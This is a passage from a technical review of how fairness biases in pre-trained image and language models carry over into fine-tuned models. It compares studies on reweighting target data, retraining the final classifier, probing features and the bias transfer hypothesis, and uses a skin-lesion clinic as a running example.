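| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A gap of −0.46 means that the model wrongly labelled men as having eyebags 46 percentage points more often than women. Moving the share from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap without visibly lowering the AUC. At 40%, the gap had almost gone and the AUC had dropped by 0.03. The "new pictures" columns assume that the developer can collect more examples to replace some of the old ones. The "reweighted" columns assume that the developer can't, and instead gives some of the existing pictures more weight in training. Reweighting also works, but less well. With only 128 pictures, reducing the gap took larger changes in the mix.

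These figures don't show how much of the original gap came from MoCo's pre-training. The target data also contained a four-to-one correlation, from which even a model with no earlier training could have learned to associate eyebags with men. Changing the mix of target data reduces the total gap, which may be enough for a developer who only cares about the final model, but it doesn't show that the inherited part is gone.

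The results on COCO were noisier, and the gaps were much smaller to begin with. One task was to recognise chairs, with 5,000 target pictures. Places, a model pre-trained on scenes, had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024, while MoCo had an AUC of 0.81 and a gap of −0.015. Raising women's share of the chair pictures from 20% to 40% left the AUC of Places at 0.84 and cut its gap to −0.002, so the developer would no longer have to choose the less accurate model to get the smaller gap.

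Wang and Russakovsky also studied under-representation in the pre-training data. They created categories by combining two subtypes, such as blond and brown hair into light hair. They pre-trained one model on only the first subtype and another on only the second, then fine-tuned both on the combined category. With 128 fine-tuning images split evenly between the subtypes, the model pre-trained without the second subtype had an AUC on that subtype 0.124 lower than the other model's, averaged over 12 such pairs. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036, about 70% smaller but still statistically significant.

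Next they made the second subtype rare in the target data too, at 10% of the positive examples, and tested how far they had to raise that share to make up for the worse starting point. Raising it to 30% was enough in six of the 12 pairs with 128 pictures and in eight of the 12 with 1,024.

Their most realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. Models trained on pictures from richer countries do badly on it, since soap, for example, may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another. The researchers fine-tuned models on 128 pictures of 15 kinds of object, 90% of them from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street. A model pre-trained on ImageNet then scored 8.4% on Dollar Street, while one pre-trained on GeoDE, a dataset designed to be geographically diverse, scored 13.1%. When the researchers raised Dollar Street's share of the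 fine-tuning data to 20%, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%.

That change amounts to about 13 pictures, and it helped more than switching to the more diverse pre-trained model. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the GeoDE model scored 13.1% with the original mix and would probably have gained from the better one as well. All three scores are also very low. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five, and five random picks from 15 objects would include it a third of the time. The models presumably had more than 15 labels to choose from, but none of them would be much use in practice. The result is still good evidence that a few well-chosen pictures can help more than a different pre-trained model.

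### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Salman and colleagues warn that a pre-trained model's biases can persist after it is adapted to clean data. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that fairly small changes to the target data can correct them. They attribute the difference mainly to frozen layers, because they always trained the whole network, while many of Salman and colleagues' experiments trained only the final classifier. Sorting Salman and colleagues' results by what the target pictures contained shows that frozen layers explain only part of the difference.

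| Cue | In the target pictures | Fixed-feature transfer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Bias survives | Survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Scattered at random | Partly survives | Removed |
| People beside dogs | Absent | Survives | Survives |
| Gender, for judging age | Women only | Survives | Survives |
| Gender, for judging age | Both, unrelated to age | Survives | Survives |
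| Tennis-ball and fence patterns | Absent | Survives | Survives |

Frozen layers explain the second row well, but in most of the other rows the bias survived full fine-tuning. In nearly all of those, the target pictures did not contain the cue, so the bias survived where the span argument would suggest. Wang and Russakovsky always had both men and women in their target data, so training could act on the gender cue. They did not test what happens when one gender is missing. Their advice to adjust the mix also depends on the developer knowing which cue to adjust, and someone adapting a model to CIFAR-10 is unlikely to think of adding tennis balls.

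The real conflict is in the fifth row, where the target data contained both genders and contradicted the bias, and every layer was trained. The bias survived even with 10,000 pictures, well over the 4,096 that were enough for eyebags. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and Russakovsky left out attributes that look different on men and women, such as "young", which is the attribute Salman and colleagues used. Salman and colleagues had also pre-trained their model on the same task, age, so its features were already tuned to give the biased answer, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's gendered model had learned gender but not eyebags. One team trained for about 200 steps with fixed settings, while the other searched for the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss. No experiment so far separates these explanations, and I can only guess that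 the shared task matters most.

The choice of network may also affect how much bias survives fine-tuning. The planted square survived full fine-tuning best in ResNet-18, and Wang and Russakovsky used ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family. Both are convolutional networks from 2015. Neither paper shows how much inherited bias would survive full fine-tuning in the much larger image models that developers can download today.

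### Pre-trained models against models trained from scratch

A developer worried about inherited bias could avoid it by training from scratch. The experiments so far mostly compare one pre-trained model with another, so they don't show whether training from scratch would be fairer.

In Wang and Russakovsky's tests on eyebags and earrings, models trained from scratch had smaller gaps between groups than pre-trained ones until the target data grew to the full 130,000 pictures, when all the models performed about the same. But with little data, the models trained from scratch were also much less accurate. This may explain some of their apparent fairness, because a model that guesses at random has the same false-positive rate for every group.

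In a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (February 2026) trained ResNet-18 on seven datasets of faces, skin lesions and birds, with and without ImageNet pre-training. They tried the same range of training settings for both. The pre-trained models were generally more accurate overall, especially where there was little training data, and tended to do better on the worst-off group. However, they did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups.

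One of the seven datasets, Fitzpatrick17k, is close to the clinic's problem. It has about 17,000 images of skin conditions, and the benchmark compares lighter with darker skin. It was also one of the two datasets where pre-training most clearly improved overall performance. If the same holds for the clinic, training from scratch to avoid an inherited bias would probably harm patients with darker skin, even if it narrowed the gap between the groups. The benchmark doesn't show how much bias the pre-trained models passed on, though, because it used only ordinary ImageNet weights, without a less biased version to compare them with.

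Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, without fine-tuning them. Larger models were not reliably fairer. In the LLaVA family, the version with 34 billion weights had higher average accuracy than the version with 7 billion (70.8% versus 68.2%), but also a larger average accuracy gap between groups (7.3 points versus 3.9). In the Gemma 3 family, the gap was 10.5 points at 4 billion weights, 2.1 at 12 billion and 3.2 at 27 billion. Switching to a different family usually made more difference than choosing a larger model.

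There is evidence on the other side. Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, compared models that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. All of the models were about equally accurate, so the smaller gaps of the scratch models can't be put down to poor performance:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between sexes | Gap between age bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, pre-trained on ImageNet | 92.3% | 0.95 points | 5.25 points |
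| VGG16, trained from scratch | 91.7% | 0.34 points | 0.99 points |
| Smaller network, trained from scratch | 91.8% | 0.40 points | 1.35 points |

Salmani and Lewis conclude that transfer learning can introduce a bias that the original task did not have. I would not put much weight on their striking age result. VGG16 is an old network, and the 6,400 scans come from only 200 people, so some of the five-year age bands must contain very few. The gap is the difference between the best and worst bands, so a handful of unusual patients could drive it. More importantly, the researchers trained only the last three layers of the pre-trained model but every layer of the models trained from scratch, so their comparison can't separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of freezing most of the network. A thesis from Ontario Tech University, *Bias and fairness in transfer learning*, reports larger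 gaps by sex, age and race after transfer learning in two applications, again compared with models trained from scratch that were nearly as accurate.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training helps with what is missing from the target data but not with biases in those data, which may help explain these mixed results. They also tested this on more than a hundred ImageNet models. For 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on other test sets, so they could measure how far a pre-trained model beat that prediction. The largest of the 55 pre-trained models had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned pictures. On sketches of the same objects, which look very different from most ImageNet photographs, some pre-trained models beat the prediction by a wide margin. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles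 the original, the best of them beat it by only 1.8 points.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same limit on CelebA's hair-colour task, in which blond men are rare. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on pictures with captions, on the whole dataset. The fine-tuned model's worst-group accuracy was hardly better than that of models trained from scratch with similar overall accuracy. The bias was in the target data, and better pre-training didn't remove it.

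The researchers made a new target set of just 64 pictures by pairing 32 photographs of women with edited copies that gave each woman the opposite hair colour, so that the pictures in each pair differed in almost nothing but hair. Fine-tuning CLIP on this set gave a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and overall accuracy stayed high. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs also avoided the bias, but they needed many more pictures to reach a comparable accuracy.

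The 64 pictures included no men, yet the model performed well on men. Salman and colleagues had also adapted a model to pictures of women only, but their model still classified men as old. With no men in the target data, both adapted models had to rely on what they had learned about men in pre-training. CLIP had learned features for hair that work on men as well as women, while Salman and colleagues had deliberately trained their model to associate men with being old.

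## Bias in the features and bias in the final classifier

A biased decision can come from an adapted model's features or from its final classifier. The features may fail to separate information that should affect the decision from information that shouldn't, or they may separate the two well while the classifier gives weight to the wrong features. The clinic's developer could fit a new final classifier to 2,000 photographs in a few seconds, but better features would require training more of the network or choosing a different pre-trained model.

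### Separate features and mixed features

A model has a classifier bias if different weights w and b, applied to the same features, would remove the bias and keep the model accurate. It has a feature bias if no choice of weights would do both. The accuracy condition is necessary because a classifier with w = 0 treats everyone alike but is useless.

This example reuses the signal s and the group marker m from the earlier examples, but s is now 1 for dangerous lesions and 0 for harmless ones. The model flags any patient with a positive score, and it should flag a patient exactly when s = 1. Suppose first that the network computes two features, s and m.

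| s | m | Right decision | Score s + 2m − 0.5 | Score s − 0.5 | Value of s + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Clear | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Flag | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Clear | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Flag | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The classifier with weights 1 and 2 flags every patient who has the marker, including those whose lesions are harmless. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0% if each combination of marker and label counts as a group. Setting the marker's weight to zero gives the right decision in all four rows, so the model's bias was in its classifier.

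Now suppose the network computes only one feature, s + m. This feature equals 1 both for a patient with a dangerous lesion and no marker and for a patient with a harmless lesion and the marker. Any final classifier, however complicated, receives the same number for both patients, so it must make the same decision about both and get one of them wrong. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at 0%.

Mixing alone does not create a feature bias. If the network computes s + m and s + 2m, both features contain m, but doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves s. If the features are s + m and s + 1.1m, a classifier can still recover s by subtracting 10 times the second from 11 times the first, but such large weights also magnify random error. If each feature has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the recovered signal is about 0.22 in the first case and 1.5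 in the second. The signal differs by only 1 between dangerous and harmless lesions, so the second classifier would be of little use.

Feature bias in real networks is therefore a matter of degree. Researchers usually fit a new final classifier on balanced data and measure how much worst-group accuracy rises. The rise measures the bias in the original classifier. If worst-group accuracy is still lower than that of a model with better features, the remaining difference measures the feature bias.

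Only a feature bias can carry over from pre-training, because the developer replaces the old final classifier. The model's reliance on the yellow square in Salman and colleagues' experiment, which partly persisted when the square was placed at random and the features were frozen, was probably a feature bias. A classifier bias in the adapted model comes from the target data.

### Deep feature reweighting

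Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that many apparent failures of features are really failures of the final classifier. One of their main test cases was Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting pictures of birds onto pictures of places. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird:

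| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of this dataset in which different shares of the pictures had matching backgrounds. They tested each model on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
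|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The training data for the model in the last row had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and on ordinary pictures the model did worse than guessing for at least one of those groups. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a model trained only on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%. It had therefore learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

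The scores fit this explanation. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to have processed the bird and the background almost independently and added their contributions in the final classifier, much like s and m in the first example.

If so, a new final classifier should be enough to correct the model. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

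1. Train the whole network on the unbalanced pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final classifier and freeze everything else.
3. Take labelled pictures that the network has not trained on, and keep the same number from each group. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 pictures each, so this leaves 532.
4. Record the 2,048 features of each picture and fit a new final classifier to them by logistic regression. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

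The regression includes a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty is important because the regression fits 2,048 weights to about 500 pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

The researchers applied the method to two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

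| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The misleading cue usually gives the right answer in that data, so a model that stops using the cue loses some average accuracy.

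The method also worked on features from networks trained without any minority-group pictures, although the new final classifier did need some. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

On CelebA, this worked better than training the network on every group and then reusing some of those pictures for the final classifier, which gave 80.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's features, which are different for minority pictures it has already trained on than for new ones, so a classifier fitted to the old pictures works less well on new ones. A developer who plans to retrain the final classifier should therefore set aside some balanced data before training the network.

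### When the features do fail

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for cases where the method breaks down. In one test, a small network sorted handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour. A network trained on digits with random colours reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. The others trained on digits whose colour matched the class most or all of the time:

| Digits in the usual colour | Before retraining | After retraining | Shortfall from 94.5% |
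|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 2.9 points |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% | 14.1 points |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% | 17.2 points |

At 95%, nearly all of the damage was in the final classifier. At 100%, retraining still recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the features had also become noticeably worse.

The clearest failure came from the Dominoes datasets, in which each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half. The right answer depends only on the bottom half. When the top digit matched the answer in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the final classifier still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

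The network's features were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as those of a network that had learned only to tell 0 from 1. A new final classifier on the digit-only network's features scored 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The digit was reliable and much easier to learn than the vehicle, so training did little to develop vehicle features. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training pictures, the network learned vehicle features, and retraining the final classifier brought accuracy close to the best achievable.

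Those networks started from random weights. The Waterbirds network started from ImageNet, and this made a large difference:

| How the features were trained | Waterbirds, after retraining | CelebA, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the target dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Target dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

So pre-training supplied most of the good features on Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pre-training. They also found that fine-tuning often improves features only slightly. The Waterbirds result offers the clinic little reassurance, because ImageNet has dozens of bird categories but none for skin lesions.

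Pre-training can also bias the features. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape, which researchers test with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a standard ResNet-50 picked one of the two objects, it chose the one with the matching shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its final classifier on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed, which raised this to 34.0%. A network trained on that version from the beginning reached 81.4%. Retraining only the final classifier produced about a fifth of that increase, so most of the preference for texture seems to be in the features.

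Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced one feature bias to the averaging step in convolutional networks such as ResNet. These networks compute a value for each feature in every region of the picture, then average those values into a single number. If a feature responds to an object in one region and to a misleading cue in another, the average combines both responses, which makes it a real counterpart of the single feature s + m.

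They tested this on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with an object. To see what the model relied on, they swapped in an object from another picture, measured how much the output changed, and did the same with the digit. They then calculated

reliance on the object = change from swapping the object / (change from swapping the object + change from swapping the digit)

and averaged it over many pictures. A model whose output moves by 7 when the object changes and by 3 when the digit changes scores 70%. The results were:

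| Model | Reliance on the object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New final classifier | 81.6% |
| New final classifier and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New final classifier and learned weighted average | 95.2% |
| Trained on pictures where the digit was uninformative | 95.6% |

The weighted average comes from a small attention module, which sets the weight of each region in each picture. Chew and Wang trained it together with the new final classifier on balanced data and left the earlier layers unchanged. Each region of the grids mostly responded to either the object or the digit, so information about the two was still separate one step before the features.

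The gain in accuracy was smaller. On the groups where digit and object did not match, accuracy rose from 67.5% after ordinary training to 75.6% with a new final classifier, and adding the weighted average raised it to 79.0%. The weighted average helped on all six main datasets, but not on coloured digits, where the colour and the shape are in the same place.

Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to a selection of features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the variation between training runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so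 the earlier layers probably hold little useful information for a developer to recover.

### Why retraining the final classifier works

Earlier researchers had reported that retraining the final classifier could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If so, developers could improve fairness without finding more examples from small groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain this finding in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (December 2025), but came to doubt it.

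Their first hypothesis had two parts. During long training, the features of all examples in a class can shrink towards the class average (neural collapse). Large groups dominate that average, so the final classifier would suit them best. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed. Gradient descent, when fitting a new classifier to them, would tend towards the boundary with the widest margin (the greatest distance from the nearest examples), which might ignore the misleading cue.

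The evidence supported neither part. The researchers trained networks on the four datasets Kirichenko and colleagues had used, for more than three times the usual number of steps, and the features still did not collapse. The new classifier was also still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual training. A group's margin poorly predicted accuracy on that group, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

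They then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data. They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the training data and the held-out data, and kept the total amount of data fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced, and it did harm when they were worse balanced.

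A retrained model also performed much like a model trained from the start on data with the same balance as the held-out set, especially on CivilComments. The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary models was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on CelebA and MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy dropped as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups were not always the best choice.

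Better balance explains most of the gain, but it doesn't explain how the new classifier shifts its weight from one cue to another, a question Hill and colleagues leave open. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel partly answer it using simpler networks, where they could identify the part that computed the misleading cue. Retraining the last layer reduced the model's reliance on that part, but when the cue was strongly correlated with the answer, the part remained in the network even after extended training.

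Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the held-out data, which can be expensive, so several variants are designed to work without them. One balances only the classes. Another, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to examples that the original model gets wrong. Apart from an adjustment for class size, the weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer and γ is a setting the developer chooses. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues argue that this balances the groups indirectly, because the model makes more mistakes on small groups.

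Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use errors differently, selecting equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class. Small groups are over-represented among the high-loss examples and large groups among the low-loss ones, so combining them gives a more balanced set.

They also point out a risk of relying on group labels. One of their datasets contains two misleading cues, but only one is labelled. Balancing the data for the labelled cue leaves the model dependent on the other, and they report that their label-free method worked better when both cues were present. If the clinic's developer balanced the photographs by skin tone, a model that also relied on rulers could still rely on them.

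Hill and colleagues' result limits what the clinic can expect from any of these methods. The clinic's photographs are already balanced by skin tone and danger, so retraining the final classifier on more photographs with the same balance would probably achieve little. If a gap between the two groups remained, the features would be the first thing to check.

### Fair decisions from biased features

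Retraining the final classifier does not change the features. In the first example, changing the weights from 1 and 2 to 1 and 0 makes the decisions fair, but m is still the second feature. A fairness penalty that acts only on the final classifier also leaves the features unchanged. This may not matter to the clinic's patients, but it matters to the next developer who adapts the model, because they will discard the final classifier that made the decisions fair.

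Researchers look for such leftover information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a person's group from the features. They freeze the model and record its features for people whose group they know, then train the probe on some of those people and test it on others. If the probe predicts the group accurately in the test, the group can be recovered from the features.

High accuracy can be misleading, partly because a probe may memorise its training examples. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) therefore measures compression, which also takes into account how much data the probe needs. The probe trains on a growing share of the examples and at each stage predicts the next batch. The better the predictions, the fewer bits are needed to record the true labels. Recording the gender of 1,000 people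 without any clues takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 250, the compression is 4.

Even compression does not show that the model learned a bias. Orgad and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a language model, for the gender of the person in a short biography. Compression was 10.12 for the pre-trained model and 4.12 after they fine-tuned it to predict occupations. It was 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing. The biographies contain names and words such as "she", and a random network's features retain some information about them.

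A model does not have to use all the information a probe can recover from its features. If a classifier gives feature s a weight of 1 and the group marker m a weight of 0, a probe would identify the marked group perfectly, but the marker would have no effect on any decision. Some group information may even be useful. For instance, a network might need to register skin tone to judge how red a lesion is. Training on the target task alone can also reduce group information. Izmailov and colleagues found that on CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many models as training went on.

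To find out whether a model uses the group information in its features, researchers have to change that information and see if the model's decisions change. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) studied gender in a small English language model and found that altering the gender information in the input layer affected the model's later behaviour. According to the paper, correcting an internal representation helps only if that representation has a causal effect on the task. The same condition applies to methods that erase group information from the features.

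Orgad and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the final classifier of a debiased model. Their main task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography. For each occupation, they subtracted the true-positive rate for men from the rate for women, then correlated that gap with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation near 1 means the model favours women in occupations with many women and men in occupations with many men.

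They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original biographies and on three altered versions. Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. They then froze each model and trained a new final classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Correlation before | Correlation after |
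|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed by far the most successful method until the researchers replaced the final classifier, which brought back most of the bias. They call this kind of debiasing superficial, though some of the improvement lasted. Another measure, of how differently the model's predictions should be read for men and women, stayed low at 1.32, compared with 9.70 for the model trained on the original data. Scrubbing left the least gender information in the features, and retraining the classifier hardly changed its result. But its correlation was already high before retraining, so scrubbing had removed little bias that could return.

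In a further test, the researchers trained only a final classifier on the subsampled biographies, without fine-tuning RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.15, even lower than the 0.32 from fine-tuning on the same data. The features can't have become less biased, because this training didn't change them. A final classifier trained on balanced data can largely ignore a cue that the features still contain, and deep feature reweighting also relies on this.

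Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network on unbalanced data and the final classifier on balanced data, while Orgad and colleagues' retraining test did the reverse. In both cases, the final classifier's decisions largely reflected the data it was last trained on. A developer who downloads a debiased model and adapts it to unbalanced data by fixed-feature transfer repeats Orgad and colleagues' test, and may get a similar result.

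Debiasing can also reduce bias in the features. In the second task, a model identified which person in a sentence a pronoun such as "she" refers to. Its performance score was 6.63 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. Adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped cut this gap to 2.30. After the researchers retrained the final classifier on the original texts, the gap was 3.67, well below the ordinary model's 6.07 after the same retraining. With names removed as well, retraining raised the gap only from 2.42 to 2.86.

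How well probing predicted task bias also depended on the task. Compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the pronoun gap before retraining and 71% after it. For the correlation in the occupation task, it accounted for only 5% and 30%. Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign of superficial debiasing, but they consider a bias found only inside a model a theoretical harm until there is evidence from a concrete task.

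## Fine-tuned language models and the dispute over bias transfer

When Orgad and colleagues retrained a debiased language model's final classifier on unbalanced biographies, most of the bias came back, so the target data matter a great deal. Researchers disagree about how much the pre-trained model also matters. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pre-trained model's biases carry over to the fine-tuned model.

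The weak form of the bias transfer hypothesis is that some of a pre-trained language model's social biases survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the target task. The strong form is that the pre-trained model mostly determines that harm. (Steed and colleagues call the strong form a "weaker version" when they introduce it, but later test it as the strong hypothesis.) If the strong form is true, a company that removes the bias from one popular model protects everyone who later adapts it, but if only the weak form is true, each developer still has to examine the target data.

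### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, in a version with 125 million weights, using two tasks.

The first task is to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, as in Orgad and colleagues' study. The dataset here has over 400,000 biographies covering 28 occupations. The researchers used a version without pronouns, so the model could pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". For each occupation, they divided the true-positive rate for people who go by "she" by the rate for people who go by "he". If the model correctly classifies 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the ratio is 0.75.

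To measure intrinsic bias for the same occupations, they took the probability that RoBERTa gives to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" before any fine-tuning:

bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the same probability with the occupation hidden. Including π corrects for one pronoun being more common overall. If naming the occupation halves the probability for "she" and doesn't change it for "he", the bias is log(1/2), or about −0.69.

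In the second task, the model flags toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It may also flag harmless comments because they mention a group. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", the researchers calculated the share of harmless comments containing the term that the model wrongly flagged, then divided it by the share for all harmless comments. A ratio of 3 means that the model wrongly flags harmless comments containing the term at three times the overall rate. (The paper's formula uses toxic comments that the model missed, but the text describes false alarms.) To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences such as "the gay person is ___" and used another model to score how negative its 20 most likely words were.

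The researchers then intervened in four ways:

- They skipped pre-training and fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa that started from random weights.
- They added random noise to the pre-trained model's word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in its first layer.
- They debiased the model with SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which gendered words differ and subtracts them.
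- They changed the target data, either by dropping biographies to balance the pronouns in each occupation or by deleting comments that mention the identity terms.

For each change, the table shows how the resulting pattern of task bias across occupations or terms correlates with the pattern from ordinary fine-tuning.

| Change | Biographies | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 0.64 |
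| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Balanced pronouns | 0.94 | – |
| Toxic comments with identity terms deleted | – | 0.99 |
| All comments with identity terms deleted | – | 0.93 |
| All of them deleted, and no pre-training | – | 0.09 |

For biographies, the pre-trained model seems to have very little effect on bias after fine-tuning. Without pre-training, RoBERTa's intrinsic bias had no relation to the original pattern (a correlation of −0.08), but its task bias after fine-tuning was nearly the same as with pre-training. Debiasing made even less difference, and at every strength of debiasing the model still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones.

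A correlation does not measure changes in the size of the biases, since it would still be 1 if every occupation's bias had halved. Steed and colleagues therefore also plotted the sizes, which hardly changed for biographies either. For toxic comments, adding noise or starting from random weights reduced the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against the term "gay", did not shrink.

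### How much the target data explain

In ordinary RoBERTa, intrinsic bias and task bias are correlated, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that the correlation arose because the pre-training text and the target data come from the same culture and contain the same stereotypes, so they used a regression to separate the effects of the two sources.

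For biographies, a 10-percentage-point increase in women's share of an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the true-positive ratio, for example from 0.80 to 0.85. Cutting intrinsic bias by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5%.

The pre-trained model had more influence on the toxicity task. When the share of a term's mentions that were toxic rose by 10 points, false alarms rose by 6.3%. When RoBERTa's negative associations with the term rose by one standard deviation, false alarms rose by 3.7%. These figures combine results from the ordinary pre-trained model and the altered ones. For the ordinary model alone, the published coefficients imply increases of about 7% and 6% respectively, so the effect of the target data is no longer clearly larger. The regressions also count each occupation or term once per sentence template, although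 its task bias is the same each time, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) ran a similar test and also attributed most of the variation in task bias to the fine-tuning data.

Balancing the biographies left the pattern almost unchanged (0.94), although it should have removed the bias if women's share of an occupation explained it. Steed and colleagues conclude that the share is only a proxy for bias in the data, because dropping some biographies doesn't change how the rest describe men and women. Orgad and colleagues had much more success with balancing, perhaps because their biographies still contained names and pronouns. Balancing can break a direct link between "she" and "nurse", but may have less effect on the subtler differences in wording that remain without pronouns.

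### When the target data never mention a group

The study's best evidence that bias is inherited from pre-training comes from a test that removed every comment mentioning an identity term from the fine-tuning data, so the model could learn nothing about those terms from fine-tuning. The pre-trained model's pattern of false alarms still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, compared with 0.09 without pre-training.

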